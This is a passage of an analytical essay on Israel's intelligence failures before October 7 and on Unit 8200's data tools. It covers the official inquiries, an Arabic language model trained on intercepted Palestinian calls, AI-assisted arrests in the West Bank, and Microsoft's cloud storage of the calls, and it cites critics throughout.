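The unit investigated itself first, and in early 2024 journalists reported that its inquiry had mostly cleared Sariel of special blame and pointed to a decade of faulty processes. An organisation's verdict on its own serving commander isn't strong evidence. In a speech to some 600 commanders in February 2025, Sariel invited them to read the unit's 148-page final report, including "my own personal mistakes". JNS's *IDF Unit 8200 chief slams army brass over Oct. 7 failures* reports that he called the massacre "not an accident" but the result of a severe disease in the army, and complained that commanders and intelligence officers had never sat down together to ask how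 they had failed.

The military published its own inquiries later that month. According to Ynetnews' *IDF Military Intelligence*, one finding was that military intelligence thought it "knew everything". A review led by Sami Turgeman, a retired major general, then examined the quality of those inquiries. The Jerusalem Post reported criticism that the handling of the attack plans hadn't been investigated, so in November 2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed another retired major general, Roni Numa, to investigate it. Zamir's decision was a surprise because he had once headed Southern Command. Numa's mandate covers only military officials, not politicians.

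The failures described so far by these inquiries, by journalists and by Sariel himself divide roughly like this:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Known link to data tools |
|---|---|---|
| Israel got the detailed plan in May 2022, about a month after Hamas had come close to using it | Collection | None |
| Nobody noticed at the time that Hamas had nearly attacked in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023 | Mainly collection | None |
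| The unit stopped live monitoring of Hamas radios | Collection | Indirect, through overconfidence |
| The unit did not learn the hour of the attack | Collection | None |
| Senior officers read the plan as a long-term ambition | Interpretation | None direct |
| Officers dismissed V.'s warnings | Interpretation | Disputed |
| Nobody told Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, about the plan | Passing on information | None |
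| Units believed that software could replace Arabic specialists | Both collection and interpretation | Direct |

The main problem with Hamas's plan, Jericho Wall, was how people read it and passed it on. Halevi had previously headed both Military Intelligence and Southern Command, yet Ynetnews reports that he learned of the plan only in late October 2023. Some senior officers who saw the 2022 version didn't know that its core dated from 2018. If they had known that Hamas had worked on it for about five years, they might have taken it more seriously and asked for more troops. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022. Southern Command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. Fixing these problems did not require better software, and a simple note on the file would have fixed some of them.

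The sensors also worked on the night before the attack. According to IsraelInfo's Russian-language report *New Details of the October 7 Failure*, Israeli intelligence learned that Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, had left home through a tunnel for his headquarters, and a drone filmed a rocket launcher being readied. Dozens or hundreds of Israeli SIM cards, depending on the account, may also have been activated in Gaza that evening. Commanders reviewed the signs and decided that there was no immediate threat.

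Numa has made the strongest official link between the failure and the tools. In July 2026, while still investigating, he said he was "very shocked" to find that serious people in the units had believed a speech-to-text program could replace listeners. He said an Arabist understands the culture and can interpret what he hears, whereas the machine only gives you the words. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports his remarks.

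The belief that Numa describes is close to Sariel's five-year forecast for the listeners' work, though Sariel added that the service would still need some of them. But Numa gave no example of a conversation that software mistranslated or that an analyst would have caught. His remarks are good evidence of a mistaken attitude, but without such an example they only weakly support the claim that it caused the surprise on October 7.

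The technology could also have done harm indirectly, even where it worked, by making officers too confident. An officer who is sure that the unit will hear about any attack in advance may treat a frightening plan as a distant ambition. Blaise Misztal, an American policy analyst whom military intelligence briefed in 2021, told the *Post* that the Israelis really believed their sensors gave them "a very good picture" of Gaza.

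This is probably the best version of the criticism, but it isn't specific to AI. Israel made a very similar mistake in 1973, without data mining. *50 years and one day* (Michael Milshtein, 2026) compares the two surprises and lists confidence in technology alongside groupthink and contempt for the enemy. Groupthink and contempt would have been enough to get V.'s warning dismissed in any decade. The cuts to Arabic specialists may well have made things worse by leaving fewer people who could back her up.

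The military has since acted as though the critics had a point. In July 2025 it was expanding training in Arabic dialects, Farsi and culture because it considered human expertise irreplaceable, according to Ynetnews' *Military Intelligence Directorate*. A year later, Elisha Ben Kimon (2026) wrote in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that the directorate was moving its people closer to the fighting and trying to become less arrogant.

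### Who has answered for it

Aharon Haliva, the head of Military Intelligence, stepped down in August 2024, and Sariel announced his resignation the next month. Sariel was still in command when he gave his angry speech in February 2025. In November 2025, after the Turgeman review, Zamir summoned him and other senior officers, as Israel Hayom reported, and dismissed him from reserve duty. The dismissal had little practical effect because he had already left active service.

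On October 4, 2026, three years and three months after V.'s email about the kibbutz, Zamir gave her a certificate of appreciation at a ceremony where the army presented its lessons from the attack. In Israel National News' *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7* (2026), published the next morning, Kempinski reports that Zamir called her a clear example of intellectual courage and told commanders they must demand that their people speak freely and not allow talk that merely pleases.

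## The Arabic language model trained on intercepted communications

"The Human-Machine Team" forecasts that machines could do more than 80 percent of listeners' and translators' tasks within five years. Brigadier General Y.S writes that intelligence organisations employ thousands of these "audio-lingual analysts", and he expects the job to have almost disappeared by 2040. Unit 8200 has since built a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Much of its training data came from the phone calls and messages of Palestinians.

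### How the forecast has held up

Sariel's five years, counted from publication, ended in May 2026. He had speech-to-text software in mind, an idea he calls decades old but only now practical. By March 2025 the unit was using small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew, sort it and search it for keywords. Commanders in the West Bank could read intercepted material without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. Machines had therefore taken over much of the routine work roughly on schedule.

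Nobody has published a count of tasks, though, and 80 percent of the tasks may require much less than 80 percent of the skill. If a program gets 95 percent of words right and its mistakes are independent, about 64 percent of 20-word sentences will contain at least one mistake. In practice, mistakes tend to fall on names, slang and code words, which are often the words an intelligence officer most needs. The unit had this kind of trouble with *batikh*, and it was cutting Arabic specialists who could have caught such errors.

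### Building the model

On March 6, 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published a joint investigation into the larger model. Three Israeli security sources with knowledge of its development confirmed that it existed, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had also discussed it publicly in a little-noticed 2024 lecture at DefenseML, a conference in Tel Aviv. His lecture makes the model's existence much more certain than the figures reported for Lavender, which rest on anonymous testimony.

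Sayedoff said the military set up a team to explore the technology when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He recalled the early excitement as "now we'll replace all intelligence officers with [AI] agents". He said the agents were supposed to read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. Sariel never proposed this in his book, where people always check the suspects.

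Using an existing model was the quickest option, so the unit asked OpenAI to let it run ChatGPT on its secure internal network. OpenAI refused. Ori Goshen, a founder of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, explained that a security agency can't use an outside service like ChatGPT and needs a system with no connection to other networks. The unit would have to train its own foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. "We had no clue how to train a foundation model," Sayedoff said, as quoted in the Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025).

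Despite OpenAI's refusal, the Israeli military later bought access to one of its models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. But an existing model would also have handled phone calls poorly. Sayedoff said that the existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of literature, news and formal letters. On the phone, people speak dialects, which differ from the standard language and from one another in vocabulary and grammar. A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text, so it does badly with kinds of speech that are rare in that text.

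Most companies train their models on text from the internet, where spoken Arabic is scarce. One of the journalists' sources pointed out that nobody posts transcripts of phone calls or private WhatsApp chats online in the quantity needed, but Unit 8200 already had them. A call telling a friend that you are waiting outside the school has no intelligence value, but a security source described such calls as "gold" for training.

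The team gathered this material in one place. Sayedoff said the team tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic" and focused on "the dialects that hate us". According to The Jerusalem Post, the team also taught the model the military vocabulary of armed groups.

One source put the training data at about 100 billion words, equivalent to some 11 million hours of speech at 150 words a minute. It is unclear how much of it came from intercepted calls. The journalists write of "millions" of conversations, but a three-minute call contains only about 450 words, so even ten million calls would supply less than 5 percent of the total. Either the unit used hundreds of millions of conversations or most of the words came from somewhere else.

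After October 7, the army called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, including officers who had built language models in the private sector, some of them at Google, Meta and Microsoft. They brought the expertise the unit had lacked. Goshen confirmed that AI21 employees also worked on the project during their reserve duty. Google said its employees' reserve duty was "not connected" to the company, while Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. Sariel had urged security services to buy more of their digital technology from private companies, but the unit got this expertise through the call-up.

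The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024. When the investigation came out, the journalists could not establish whether the unit had started using the model.

### Asking a model about a person

The sources said the model's main purpose was to "answer questions" about particular people under surveillance. Goshen said an officer with such a tool could, for example, ask whether two people had ever met or whether someone had ever committed a particular act, instead of typing keywords.

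Sariel had wanted something similar. One of his sample questions is a search for a person who spoke to someone in Iran, lives 100 metres from a suspicious place, was seen driving north in the past hour and didn't sleep at home last night. An ordinary database would return any matching records, while a language model composes a plausible answer. Goshen warned that "often, the answer makes no sense", a failing that engineers call hallucination.

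Engineers can reduce this risk by making the program first retrieve the relevant calls and then answer only from those, with links so that an officer can listen to the originals. Goshen considered this kind of retrieval from scattered sources the most valuable use of the technology. A model that answers from its training alone is unreliable on facts such as whether two Palestinians have met, even if it has learned how Palestinians talk from billions of words of conversation. The tool's safety depends heavily on which design the unit chose, and the sources didn't say.

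Sariel's rule that an analyst who finds nothing has asked the wrong question is especially dangerous with a language model. An analyst who keeps rephrasing his question will probably get an answer eventually, whether or not the data contains one, whereas with a database he may just waste time.

Zach Campbell, a technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, called these models "guessing machines" and worried that their guesses could incriminate people. He added that people who use such a tool without having built it tend to trust it more. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at the University of Oxford, thought that an analyst with a tool like ChatGPT might detect threats that people would miss, but might also draw false connections, with serious consequences.

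Some errors occur before anyone asks the model a question. The Associated Press has reported that the risks of Israel's military AI include mistranslations and faulty data in individual profiles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). An intelligence officer told the agency that intercepted calls were among the factors in a person's Lavender score. A wrong word in a transcript could therefore help put someone on a list of people to bomb. A fluent summary makes such mistakes harder to spot because it leaves out the awkward sentence that might have raised a doubt.

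### Arrests in the West Bank

The army's use of small models is the best evidence of how it might use the large one. Two sources told +972 that the small models helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. A third source described a model that picked out people whose words suggested "troublemaking". The army had also used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids on West Bank towns and villages.

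Anger is weak evidence of a planned attack, because very few angry people attack anyone. People can also say violent things as a joke or while quoting someone else, and a transcript omits their tone of voice.

Bias can enter at the same point. If a model learns from past arrests who is suspicious, it will also learn the habits of the officers who made those arrests, and new arrests will then seem to confirm its predictions. It isn't clear whether the unit trained its models this way. The Guardian asked how the unit kept its models from making inaccuracies and biases worse, and got no answer.

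The Israeli intelligence sources were most worried about the number of arrests, a problem that better accuracy wouldn't solve. They said that commanders could now pick people to arrest from growing lists of suspects in each town and village. One said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month". Several added that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, in which the army holds someone for six months without charge or trial, on undisclosed evidence, and can then extend the term.

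If the threshold for arrest is low enough, a better model leads to more arrests. Suppose a model correctly reported that a man had cursed the soldiers at a checkpoint. If a commander with a quota could detain him for that, the man would be in prison even though the report was accurate.

The sources believed that the small models had significantly increased the frequency of arrests. They were in a position to see this, but they gave no figures, and the army would probably have arrested many more people after October 7 even without the models. A better test would be to compare areas where commanders got the tools early with areas where they got them late.

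The military did not answer detailed questions about the large model. It told +972 that any use of technological tools goes through "a rigorous process led by professionals, in order to ensure maximum accuracy". It told the Guardian only that it uses various intelligence methods to stop terrorist activity by hostile organisations. A rigorous process would be a good reply to the worry about invented answers if the military described it, but it would not address the complaint about quotas.

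### The people in the training data

Palestinians didn't consent to the recordings, but spying never involves consent. This project is unusual because it makes harmless calls valuable. An intelligence service normally justifies listening to someone by what it hopes to learn about a threat, which gives it a reason to ignore or delete everything else. When every conversation is useful for training, the service has a reason to record everybody and keep it all.

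Campbell objected that the unit was taking "highly personal information" from people who were not suspected of anything to build a tool that could later help establish suspicion. Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, said that Palestinians had become subjects in Israel's laboratory. Human Rights Watch (2024) had already argued that Israel's digital tools in Gaza relied on systematic surveillance of all residents and on data collected in ways incompatible with international human rights law.

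Training is arguably less intrusive than ordinary eavesdropping, because no officer needs to hear the call outside the school. A model that understood dialect well might also clear people whom a bad translation had incriminated. But models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and this one was meant to answer questions about individuals from the same population. The unit's record also matters, because soldiers who had served there testified more than a decade ago that they monitored uninvolved civilians for debts, illnesses or sexual orientation that Israel could use for blackmail.

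The new tools make that kind of search much easier. An intelligence source who had followed the models' development said he could use them to track human rights activists or Palestinian construction in parts of the West Bank, and that with so much data "you can direct it toward any purpose you choose".

Sariel writes that companies such as Google know more about the population than Stalin knew about his, and calls this a challenge for "our freedom and human rights". Yet later in the book he presents Google's ambition to know "everything about everyone" as the model for intelligence work. He doesn't discuss what that would mean for people who live under a foreign army and can't vote out the government that controls it.

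The CIA has a similar tool for analysing open sources, and British agencies are developing their own models. Former American and British security officials told the journalists that Israel was taking greater risks than their own services in bringing AI into intelligence analysis.

### Where the calls were stored

Storing so many recordings takes a great deal of space. Sariel writes that security services must move their secret data to the cloud, and that only companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft have large enough clouds. He asks how a service could use the "Amazon cloud" and still feel secure, and calls the CIA's decision to work with Amazon "just the first step".

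From 2022, during Sariel's command, Unit 8200 reportedly kept intercepted calls from Gaza and the West Bank in a "customised and segregated area" of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that the system captured millions of calls a day and let officers replay and analyse them. Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was not told what kind of data the unit intended to store.

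Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland. At the usual data rate for a digital phone line, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 400 million hours of calls, far more speech than the language model's training set. But it is unclear how much of the data belonged to the unit and how much was audio. The archive and the model may well have drawn on the same recordings, though this is an inference.

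Intelligence sources said that officers used the stored calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza. In May 2025, before the archive became public, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It conceded that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

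On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. They had examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's files. Microsoft's findings therefore support the account of the storage, but the claim that the files were intercepted calls still rests on the journalists' sources and documents.

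The decision probably came too late to deprive the unit of its archive. Within days of the August article, the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sariel had worried about whether a commercial cloud could keep secrets, but he didn't consider that the company might object to what a customer was doing.

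Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli branch, left in May 2026 after an inquiry by the company's headquarters. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the inquiry concerned whether the branch had been open enough with headquarters about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems.

Microsoft then closed its review. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company reports that the lawyers' findings had not changed and promises stricter checks before national security contracts, among other steps. Employees can now report concerns anonymously. Daniel Edelson covered the new rules on June 7, 2026, in the Hebrew report *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200*. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including language translation.

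The Decoder, citing Globes, reported in May that the ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, and that military computing units had already shifted much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Both companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, partly to keep the data out of foreign regulators' reach.

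On December 7, 2026, the campaign group Ekō and the Dutch organisation The Rights Forum asked the Netherlands' privacy regulator to investigate Palestinians' personal data at Microsoft's Dutch data centre. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) describes whistleblower documents that link the data to a smartphone app run by the Israeli government. The complaint therefore concerns a different system from the archive of calls.
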